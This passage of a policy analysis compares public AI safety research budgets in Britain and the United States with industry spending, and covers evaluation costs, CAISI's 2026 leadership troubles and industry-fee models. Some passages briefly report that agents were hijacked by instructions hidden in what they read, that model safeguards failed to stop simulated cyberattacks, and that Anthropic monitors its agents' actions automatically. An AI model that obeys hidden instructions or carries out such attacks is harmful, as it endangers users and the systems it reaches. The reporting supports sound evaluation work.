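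Even so, some private research groups are large compared with public ones. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, received more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is three times CAISI's annual funding, although the commitments may cover more than one year. Donations could also grow a lot. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from an estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion a year in giving to all causes, and models a range for how much of that might reach AI safety.

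### The ratio and how far it moves

The ratio of interest is public spending on AI risk research divided by industry spending:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{public spending on AI risk research per year}}{\text{industry spending per year}}$$

The table divides each of five public totals by the four companies' capital expenditure ($730 billion), and by Anthropic's spending on R&D computing ($20 billion) and on safety computing ($1.2 billion). Pounds convert at $1.33, and the British totals exclude the extra £120 million.

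| Public spending per year | Share of capital expenditure | Share of Anthropic's R&D computing | Share of Anthropic's safety computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, $10 million | 0.0014% | 0.05% | 0.8% |
| UK AISI, $80 million | 0.011% | 0.4% | 7% |
| US institute and grants, $14–50 million | 0.002–0.007% | 0.07–0.25% | 1–4% |
| UK institute and grants, $94–132 million | 0.013–0.018% | 0.5–0.7% | 8–11% |
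| Both countries, $108–182 million | 0.015–0.025% | 0.5–0.9% | 9–15% |

The ratio of public to industry spending ranges from 0.0014% to 15%, a difference of about 11,000 times, mostly because of the choice of denominator. Counting everything that both governments spend, instead of CAISI alone, multiplies the ratio by 11 to 18. Dividing by industry spending on safety research instead of capital expenditure multiplies it by about 600. Campaigners will therefore use capital expenditure to make public spending look negligible, while ministers will use safety research to make it look respectable.

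Safety research is the closest like-for-like comparison, but if Anthropic halved its safety spending, the governments' ratio would double without any increase in public funding. R&D spending is a better guide to how fast companies produce new systems that someone should examine. Both columns also make government spending look larger relative to the industry's than it is, because they include only one company.

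The two governments' combined funding of $108 million to $182 million is between a fifth and a third of what philanthropic donors gave in 2025, and 6% to 10% of what they may give in 2026. Coefficient Giving's public grants in 2025 were more than twice the highest estimate of that government funding, though its grants cover more than research.

Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million over the 2,208 hours of its third quarter, or about $7.7 million an hour. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million equals about 1.3 hours of that revenue, and UK AISI's £60 million equals a little over ten hours. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so the revenue was not money it had to spare.

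The change over time is more informative than the number of hours. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic took about 16 hours to earn $10 million. CAISI's budget has stayed the same while the company it may have to test has grown twelvefold. CAISI's budget has also shrunk relative to the four companies' capital expenditure, though more slowly, from 0.004% of the total in 2024 to about a third of that share now. Such trends are useful even if much of the spending in the denominator is irrelevant, provided the irrelevant share stays roughly constant.

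### Whether data centres belong in the comparison

A defender of small budgets can object that measuring a thing costs far less than building it. A bridge that costs ten times as much to build does not cost ten times as much to inspect, and researchers can reuse many of their tests when a developer trains its next model on more chips.

That is right about most of the $730 billion, but less so about the chips on which companies run their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software depends on research labour $L$ and R&D computing $C$:

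$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Under this model, a company that quadruples its R&D computing while its research labour stays the same makes progress almost 1.9 times as fast. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts that share below half after allowing for the extra computing that Anthropic would have bought to keep its faster researchers busy. The exact exponents are debatable, but chips used this way are research equipment, like an astronomer's telescope, so leaving out all data centres would understate companies' research spending.

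Critics of small budgets can respond to the point about bridges by arguing that more industry spending also means more to measure. Computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, making larger models and wider consumer use possible, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in one year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

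Use has clearly grown very quickly, but the work of measuring it need not grow as fast. The leading companies still release only a handful of frontier models a year, and a dangerous ability found in one copy of a model is present in every copy. Software can also do much of the monitoring. IT之家 reported that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and that an automatic system had blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent.

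A company can monitor a billion actions with a small staff. But its staff see only the one transcript in 2,000 that the software flags, and someone has to check whether it flags the right ones. Checking gets harder as the agents become more capable, and a government that wants independent evidence cannot leave all of it to the company.

Nobody has measured how quickly the cost of studying AI risks rises with industry spending. The table shows what would happen if the link were quite weak, with the cost rising only as the square root or cube root of industry spending. It assumes that CAISI's budget in 2024 and UK AISI's in 2025/26 were adequate, and that industry spending keeps growing at its recent rate.

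| Assumed growth in the cost of research | CAISI in 2026 (actual: $10 million) | UK AISI in 2027/28 (about £100 million if the increase covers three years) |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of Anthropic's computing bill, which grows fourfold a year | $40 million | £264 million |
| Cube root of the same bill | $25 million | £166 million |
| Square root of the four companies' capital expenditure, which nearly tripled in two years | $17 million | £113 million |

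CAISI falls behind in every row. UK AISI nearly keeps up in the last row but falls well short in the others, even after the £120 million increase. The first two rows probably exaggerate the industry's growth, because Anthropic has grown unusually fast. Cheaper automated testing could also hold costs down further.

The objection therefore shows that public research need not rise in step with capital expenditure, but it does not justify a flat budget. CAISI fails the strictest of the three standards, public research in proportion to the industry, even with a large allowance for the low cost of measurement. The British case depends on assumptions that reasonable people could dispute.

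### Britain and the United States compared

CAISI's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report of 8 November 2026 carried by ABC News. That figure excludes the £120 million increase in UK AISI's budget. If the increase covers the three years to March 2030, CAISI's $10 million will be about one-thirteenth of the British budget from April 2027, or about a fifth if Congress provides the $27 million that the administration requested. Under other assumptions about the period, the $10 million would be between one-eleventh and one-twenty-fourth of the British budget.

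American spending looks larger in cash terms than it does relative to the country's population and GDP. The next table uses round figures of 70 million people and £3.1 trillion of GDP for Britain, and 340 million people and $32 trillion for the United States.

| Measure | UK AISI | CAISI | British figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current budgets (£60 million and $10 million)** | | | |
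| Cash | $80 million | $10 million | 8 |
| Per head | $1.14 | $0.03 | 39 |
| Per $1 million of GDP | $19 | $0.31 | 62 |
| **Possible budgets (£100 million and $27 million)** | | | |
| Cash | $133 million | $27 million | 5 |
| Per head | $1.90 | $0.08 | 24 |
| Per $1 million of GDP | $32 | $0.84 | 38 |

Including grants narrows the gap between British and American spending but makes its size much less certain. Britain's institute and grants together cost 2 to 9 times as much as America's in cash, 9 to 46 times as much per head, and 15 to 73 times as much relative to GDP.

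Total spending is the fairest measure of how much evidence a government can produce. A study of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon costs the same in a large country as in a small one, and its findings are no less useful when 340 million people share them. The United States does not need five times as many tests as Britain just because it has five times as many people. Spending per person and relative to GDP shows how willing a government is to pay, and the American record is much worse on those measures.

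American officials could say, with some justification, that these totals leave out research by the military and the intelligence agencies, and that American companies and donors already pay for a great deal of safety work. But most of the leading developers are in the United States, so it has more to test and more to gain from testing well. The Associated Press remarked that Britain, which has a larger institute, is far less known for frontier technology. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

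### Road safety and nuclear regulation

The same Associated Press report contrasts AI testing with the work of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its staff crash cars with dummies inside into walls, publish the results and set national standards. Congress gave the agency about $1.3 billion in fiscal 2024. Most of that went to the states as grants, which left roughly $400 million, about 40 times CAISI's budget, for the agency's own research, testing and enforcement.

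The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American reactors, had a budget of about $950 million in the same year. The country has just over 90 commercial power reactors, so this is about $10 million per reactor, roughly what the federal government gives CAISI to study the whole AI industry. The commission's budget also covers its oversight of new designs, radioactive materials and waste.

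The road safety agency's budget looks less generous when measured against the size of the industry. Americans buy around 16 million new vehicles a year at nearly $50,000 each, or about $800 billion in total, and the agency's $400 million is 0.05% of that. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $105 billion a year by August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). UK AISI's budget is about 0.08% of that revenue, which is a larger share than the road safety agency's, while CAISI's is about 0.01%, or about a fifth of the agency's share. CAISI's share would be larger in a strict comparison, because the AI revenue is worldwide and the vehicle sales are only American.

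Both agencies are regulators, so neither is a close match for an AI institute. Much of their money pays for inspections, licences, recalls and enforcement. These are costs of binding rules, which evidence-first policy postpones. Their budgets are a better guide to what a government might spend after deciding to regulate AI than to what it should spend on finding out whether regulation is needed.

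The harms also differ in how easily they can be measured. Around 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so the road safety agency can count deaths and check whether a new standard reduces them. Researchers have no such count for the worst AI risks. A sceptic can see this as a reason to spend more on road safety, because cars are certainly killing people, and a supporter of AI risk research as a reason to fund that research, because a government has more to learn about AI.

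Crash tests also stay valid longer than AI tests, because a car's structure hardly changes after it leaves the factory, whereas an AI company can update a model overnight or connect it to new tools that make it more dangerous. That could make AI testing more expensive for each product, even though it needs no crash dummies or concrete walls. Reactor operators pay most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs through fees, so Congress does not have to fund its full $950 million budget from taxes.

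## What the evidence costs and what the money has bought

CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for about 33 staff at a full cost of $300,000 each, not counting computing. It could instead pay for three to six published evaluations of new AI models, or for two large laboratory trials of whether AI helps beginners do something dangerous. Besides being short of money, CAISI lost two directors in 2026, and the Trump administration reportedly told it to pause its public reports.

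### The price of each kind of evidence

The computing for a capability test is cheap. UK AISI and CAISI have both used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to attack in 32 steps. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that companies charge for. The highest token price in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) is $4.50 per million. At that price, ten attempts, or up to a billion tokens, would cost at most $4,500. For a model priced ten times as high, they would cost at most $45,000.

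Staff time costs more. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack, which would cost about $2,000 at the roughly $203,000 a year in pay and benefits for a new NIST post. The larger expense is building the network and replacing it when it becomes too easy to attack. The most capable models have already completed the whole attack in six and seven of their ten attempts, and a test that every leading model passes can't be used to tell which is most dangerous.

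NIST's budget request for 2027 allows a rough estimate of what a finished report costs. About $11 million of the proposed increase is for rapid tests, and NIST expects the increase to raise the number of published reports from 5 a year to 12, starting in 2029. That is about $1.6 million for each extra report, or about $2.8 million in 2027, when the money would produce only four more. These figures are probably too high, because the $11 million would also pay for tests that NIST doesn't publish.

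Dividing past spending by past evaluations gives a lower figure. CAISI announced in early May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. By then, Congress had provided about $26 million, counting the current year up to that point. Even if CAISI had spent all of it on evaluations, the average cost would have been no more than about $650,000.

A capability test shows what a model can do by itself. To find out whether the model helps a beginner, researchers need a controlled trial. They randomly give volunteers either an AI model or only ordinary internet access, then compare how many in each group complete the task. CAISI is still working out how best to run such trials, and published draft practices on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

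The cost depends mostly on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose they want an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If a share $p_1$ of people succeed without AI and a share $p_2$ succeed with it, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

people. If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, a trial needs about 120 people in total. If it raises the rate only from 10% to 20%, the trial needs about 400.

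Such a trial has no standard price, so these estimates depend on assumptions. If each volunteer costs $1,000 for a task at a desk, and running the study takes three staff-years, the trial costs $0.7 million with 120 people and $1.0 million with 400. A biology trial also needs bench space, materials and close supervision. If that raises the cost to $10,000 per volunteer, the trial would cost $1.8 million with 120 people and $4.6 million with 400, nearly half of CAISI's annual budget.

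Some possible harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, build up slowly, so researchers have to follow the same people for months to study them. If 5% of participants drop out each month, about 54% remain after a year, so a study that needs 2,000 people at the end has to recruit 3,700 at the start. Paying them $10 for each monthly survey would cost about $320,000, and two staff-years would bring the total to about $0.7 million. This is cheap by the standards of AI, but the study would take at least a year however much money it had. Researchers would also have to rely on participants' memories of how they used AI, unless the company that runs the chatbot shares its records.

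| Unit of evidence | Approximate cost | Number that $10 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for ten attempts at one cyber test | Up to $4,500 | More than 2,000 |
| Completed evaluation, from CAISI's past spending | Up to $650,000 | 15 or more |
| Extra published evaluation, from NIST's request | $1.6–2.8 million | 3–6 |
| Trial with beginners at a desk | $0.7–1.0 million | 10–14 |
| Trial with beginners in a laboratory | $1.8–4.6 million | 2–5 |
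| Year-long study of 2,000 users | $0.7 million | 14 |
| Government specialist for a year, at full cost | $300,000 | 33 |

The assumed $300,000 for a specialist consists of $203,000 for pay and benefits and about $97,000 for office space, equipment, travel and management. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. A team of 33 would be consistent with that if the comparison is between technical staff.

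Transformer also put CAISI's funds for the year at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund that is spread over two years. At the same full cost per person, $15 million would support 50 people until the loan ran out. The General Services Administration runs the fund, so the $4.3 million that NIST received from it in 2025 may be part of the loan. If CAISI has to repay the loan from later budgets, the loan has only let it spend that money earlier.

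NIST's planned maximum salary is $169,279, while frontier AI companies have advertised research jobs with base salaries of more than $300,000, not counting any shares. If CAISI matched those salaries and its full cost per person rose to $600,000, its $10 million would pay for only 16 people.

### What UK AISI has produced

UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models. It has repeated some tests over several years, which a one-year grant would not have allowed, so it can show how quickly abilities have changed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, compared with about a tenth of the time in early 2024.

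In July 2026 UK AISI published an analysis of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models at cyberattacks. The institute tested GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks when it came out. Short tasks at four levels of difficulty tested single skills, and simulated networks tested whether the models could plan and carry out a long attack. The size of the gap matters for policy because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. A company can restrict a dangerous ability in a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

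UK AISI has also given its findings directly to the companies, which can fix flaws found before release without waiting for regulation. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. The comparison may be a little unfair to CAISI, because companies choose what to include in these documents and CAISI may have reported flaws privately.

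### The joint study of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly studied Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The institutes published their preliminary findings on 23 July, so defenders had four days' warning.

The first test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in an average of 20.

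The second test was The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four connected parts of a network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying in either test.

One success in ten attempts shows that Kimi K3 can do it, but the true success rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45% (95% confidence interval). If the institutes ran 100 attempts and got ten successes, the range would narrow to between 5% and 18%. At $4.50 per million tokens, those 100 attempts would cost at most $45,000, which is a low price for the added precision.

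More attempts would not make the simulated network more realistic. It has no staff or software defending it, models are not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a way in. The institutes had also switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could get those models to do. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, and their overall score for its cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone.

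### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Most of CAISI's published evaluations are about Chinese models. The first, in September 2025, covered several DeepSeek models. NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also far more vulnerable to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed later that year and judged the model to be the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time of the model's release.

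CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 is the best example of what a public tester adds. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, and two of the nine used material that developers could not have trained on. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test to check that it had set the model up properly.

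CAISI combined the nine results with a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Each model has an ability $\theta$, each task has a difficulty $\delta$, and the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are about 14 times as high. On a task where DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

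The single score combines very different results. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on CAISI's hardest cyber challenges DeepSeek V4 solved 32% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI weights five fields equally, and different weights would change the size of the gap. A minister worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the cyber result than from the overall eight-month figure.

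The gap may also be shrinking. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and about as good at cyberattacks as Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyberattacks, the field that worries governments most. These estimates are less precise than they sound because each is based on a comparison with a single model. The assessment also found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models, but noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway.

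CAISI has also written guidance on the statistics of AI testing and on monitoring AI systems after release, according to NIST. In October 2026 it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents, as the NSA (2026) announced. This is a respectable output for about $10 million a year, but the public has seen only a handful of the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May.

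### CAISI's troubles in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The department described the decision more mildly. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still being brought on board when the department picked Chris Fall instead, and that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

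CAISI's work seemed to be expanding at first. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the Commerce Department had announced agreements on 5 May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the department removed the section about those agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer.

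On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It required the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

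Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, may have been the first senator to object publicly. He supported the NSA's role, but in a letter on 26 June he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

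Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall resigned in July after about three months, and that the departure was confirmed on 20 July. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head of CAISI while keeping his own job.

On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask why the White House had ousted both directors and blocked CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda, although the administration's AI Action Plan had assigned it that work. He asked for a reply by 1 September.

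By autumn the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in *The Information*. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier. In November the Associated Press reported on ABC News that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the agency still had no permanent director.

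### What CAISI stopped publishing

The Associated Press also wrote that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research", which goes too far. After the June order, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint study of Kimi K3 on 23 July. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 to 17 September. The October guidance and the November draft on trials with beginners followed.

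All three of those reports are about Chinese models. A pause that applies only to American models would explain this, but CAISI had published little about American models before the order either. The last evaluation of an American model on NIST's list is a joint test with UK AISI from late 2024. Since then the list has included a notice about CAISI's work with American developers, but no full report on one of their models. Outsiders can't tell whether the order stopped reports that CAISI was about to publish.

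CAISI's reports on Chinese models include some information about American models, which it uses for comparison. The DeepSeek V4 report gives scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on all nine tests, and for GPT-5.4 mini on eight of them. The Kimi K3 study shows how well the best American models, with their safeguards off, can attack a network. But neither report examines how well American models' safeguards work when they are on, which an American legislator would most need to know.

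Khanna's complaint about censorship is harder to blame on the June order, because CAISI published its DeepSeek V4 report a month before the order, and that report has no censorship results. CAISI may have dropped the subject because it had a small staff and more urgent work on cyberattacks.

There are legitimate reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals, and a company may share more if it knows its weaknesses will stay private. Officials can also use secret findings to protect hospitals and banks. But if the findings stay secret, most members of Congress would have to vote on AI laws without having seen the evidence. CAISI could publish overall scores without the details, as it did for Kimi K3.

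### Independence and influence

Critics of moving CAISI closer to the White House fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. CAISI has never been legally independent, since it already answers to a member of the president's cabinet. But the new arrangement bypasses NIST, which has a reputation for technical work that does not depend on who is president.

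There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result, and one report suggests that in May 2026 CAISI could still publish findings unwelcome to an administration that wants American companies to dominate the market. The report found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. In 2025, CAISI had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

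Altering results would also be risky, because other researchers can download the same Chinese models and repeat the public tests. Suppressing a report is much easier, since nobody outside knows it exists. If officials publish only the reports they like, the public can't judge whether American models are safe from the lack of bad news about them.

Supporters argue that working closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but according to Transformer, its findings had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest between advisers close to the president. A White House official told *The Information* that coordination problems with the Commerce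 Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to those decisions.

The case for more money is weaker. The administration had requested $27 million before the reporting lines changed. The Democrats who take over the House in January may be less willing to expand a testing centre if they think the White House controls what it publishes.

Both sides could be right, because advice can have more influence inside the government while becoming less credible outside it. The loss of credibility matters more for a government that says it wants evidence before it regulates. Companies, courts and other countries would have to accept the evidence for a rule, and they will be suspicious of a tester that answers to the president's staff.

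### What more money would solve

More money would help CAISI with recruitment, access to models and permission to publish, though to different degrees. Some people in Washington think these are its main problems and that a bigger budget would not fix them, and they are partly right.

More money would help most with recruitment. CAISI could hire more people, and could pay them more if Congress relaxed the limits on salaries. Transformer wrote that CAISI had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. People like him accept lower pay because they think the work is important. The treatment of Burns will have made them more cautious, because leaving a well-paid job for the government is much riskier if the White House can end the new one within a week. Larger salaries would compensate for some of that risk, but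 a fixed term for the director would address it directly and cost nothing.

More funding would help a little with access. Companies voluntarily let UK AISI and CAISI test their models, and they are more likely to keep doing so if the testers find flaws that the companies' own staff have missed, which a better-funded institute can do more often. UK AISI staff can already test leading models before release and learn about the companies' development methods. But a company with something to hide can still refuse, however well funded the tester is.

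More money would not secure permission to publish. If the administration allows no reports on American models, even ten times as many tests would produce no public reports on them. The government would still know more, and could use the findings to defend its own networks. UK AISI has no better legal protection than CAISI, since it can publish only if ministers let it, but it has had steadier political support.

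CAISI's budget matters despite the other limits. A laboratory trial that could show whether AI helps beginners make a biological weapon might use up half of a year's funding, and permission to publish is of little use if CAISI cannot afford the study. The administration could lift the restrictions within days at almost no cost, whereas hiring and training a larger team would take a year or more. It would make sense to do both, starting by publishing the reports that CAISI has already finished.

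## Who should pay for independent research

General taxation provides most of the funding for UK AISI and CAISI, and neither country makes AI companies pay for research on the risks of their products. The companies could easily afford it. A 0.1% charge on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would raise about $105 million a year, more than ten times CAISI's budget.

Tax money comes from the public, and the legislature decides how much an institute gets. A compulsory fee comes from the companies, which can't choose the amount or the recipient. A company that contributes voluntarily chooses both and can stop paying when it likes. If it gives in-kind support, it also chooses what the researchers receive.

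The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the tasks the AI Action Plan gives CAISI would cost at least $84 million a year, or $26 million for a minimal version. The larger sum includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and tracking AI progress. Most of it would pay for staff, at about $350,000 per person including overheads. The think tank wants Congress to appropriate the money, but it also suggests that NIST move some from its main research account. It says managers can redirect about 70% of that account. The $10 million ceiling that Congress set for 2026 would be an obstacle.

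### How reactor owners pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded work, from the companies it regulates.

1. Congress sets the commission's budget.
2. The commission subtracts the excluded work, such as some security activities, preparing rules for new kinds of reactor, and university research grants. In fiscal 2024 that left roughly $800 million of the $950 million budget to recover.
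3. It bills companies for work done for them in particular, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant, at a little over $300 an hour.
4. It divides the remaining cost among licence holders as annual fees, which come to around $5 million for a power reactor.

For reactors, the last step is roughly

$$\text{annual fee} = \frac{\text{cost of overseeing reactors} - \text{hourly charges}}{\text{number of reactors}}$$

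The fees offset the appropriation, so the commission can't enlarge its budget by billing more.

Under this formula, if 10 of 90 reactors closed and the cost of oversight stayed the same, the fee for each remaining reactor would rise by 12.5%. Owners complained about this for years, and the 2019 law capped the annual fee. Hourly billing is also hard on a start-up with an unfamiliar design, because the review takes longer and the company has no sales yet. Congress responded in 2024 with a law that cut the hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants by more than half.

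The exclusion of university grants is relevant to AI because Congress left some of the research to taxpayers even in an industry that pays for nearly all of its own regulation.

### How drug companies pay for drug reviews

Congress created fees for drug reviews at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1992 and has to renew them every five years. The current terms run until September 2027. Each year the FDA calculates a revenue target by adjusting a base amount in the law for inflation and workload. It collects about 20% of the target from companies applying for approval and 80% from annual charges on prescription drugs already approved.

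In fiscal 2026 the FDA charged $4.68 million for a drug application with clinical data and about $442,000 a year per product. A company pays for the review whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The fees bring in roughly $1.5 billion a year, and the FDA can collect them only if Congress also provides a minimum amount of tax money, so Congress can't simply replace tax money with fees.

The companies get deadlines in return. The FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and 90% of priority applications within six. It used the money to hire reviewers, and typical approval times fell from around two years to around one.

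Economists and doctors disagree about how much harm faster drug approval did. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed their data. Philipson and colleagues estimated in the same year that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had taken at most 56,000. Both findings could be right, since a policy can be good on average and still lead reviewers to make hasty decisions near a deadline.

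The renewal of the FDA's industry fees is the more worrying feature for a research institute. Every five years the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry, whose fees pay for well over half of its work on human drugs. No company can buy an approval this way, but the industry as a whole gets a say in what the agency spends its time on.

### Proposals to charge AI developers

Reactor owners and drug companies pay because they need government approval. CAISI doesn't grant approvals, and its tests are voluntary, so a developer that disliked the fee could stop taking part. A government that puts off binding safety rules therefore can't copy either system directly. It could still impose a levy, which would require companies to pay without regulating how they build their models.

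The most concrete American proposal was in Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. CAISI could also charge fees to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and to the private organisations it would license to audit them.

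Obernolte and Trahan dropped most of that from the successor bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI. The bill gives the work to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, with no authorised sum, no special hiring powers and "extremely limited fee authority".

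The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead make industry pay for private checks. It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and bar either side from holding a financial interest in the other. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), Congress's watchdog would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. This scrutiny would be important because a verifier that depends on a few very rich clients is under financial pressure to keep each of them.

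ControlAI, a campaign group, wants fees from developers to fund the American institute, following what it calls the FDA's "proven approach to industry partnership". Its proposal also includes a regulator that would license frontier developers, so supporters of evidence-first policy are unlikely to accept the whole package. President Trump has also hinted at a public "contribution" from AI companies, but he offered few details (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*), and nothing suggests that he had research in mind.

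### OpenAI's call for public money

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) recommends that Congress make CAISI permanent and fund it well enough to test frontier models, write standards and certify outside assessors. It also calls for competitive pay, classified computing and grants for independent testing groups, but does not propose a charge on the industry.

Once CAISI has the capacity, OpenAI would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory before the release of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

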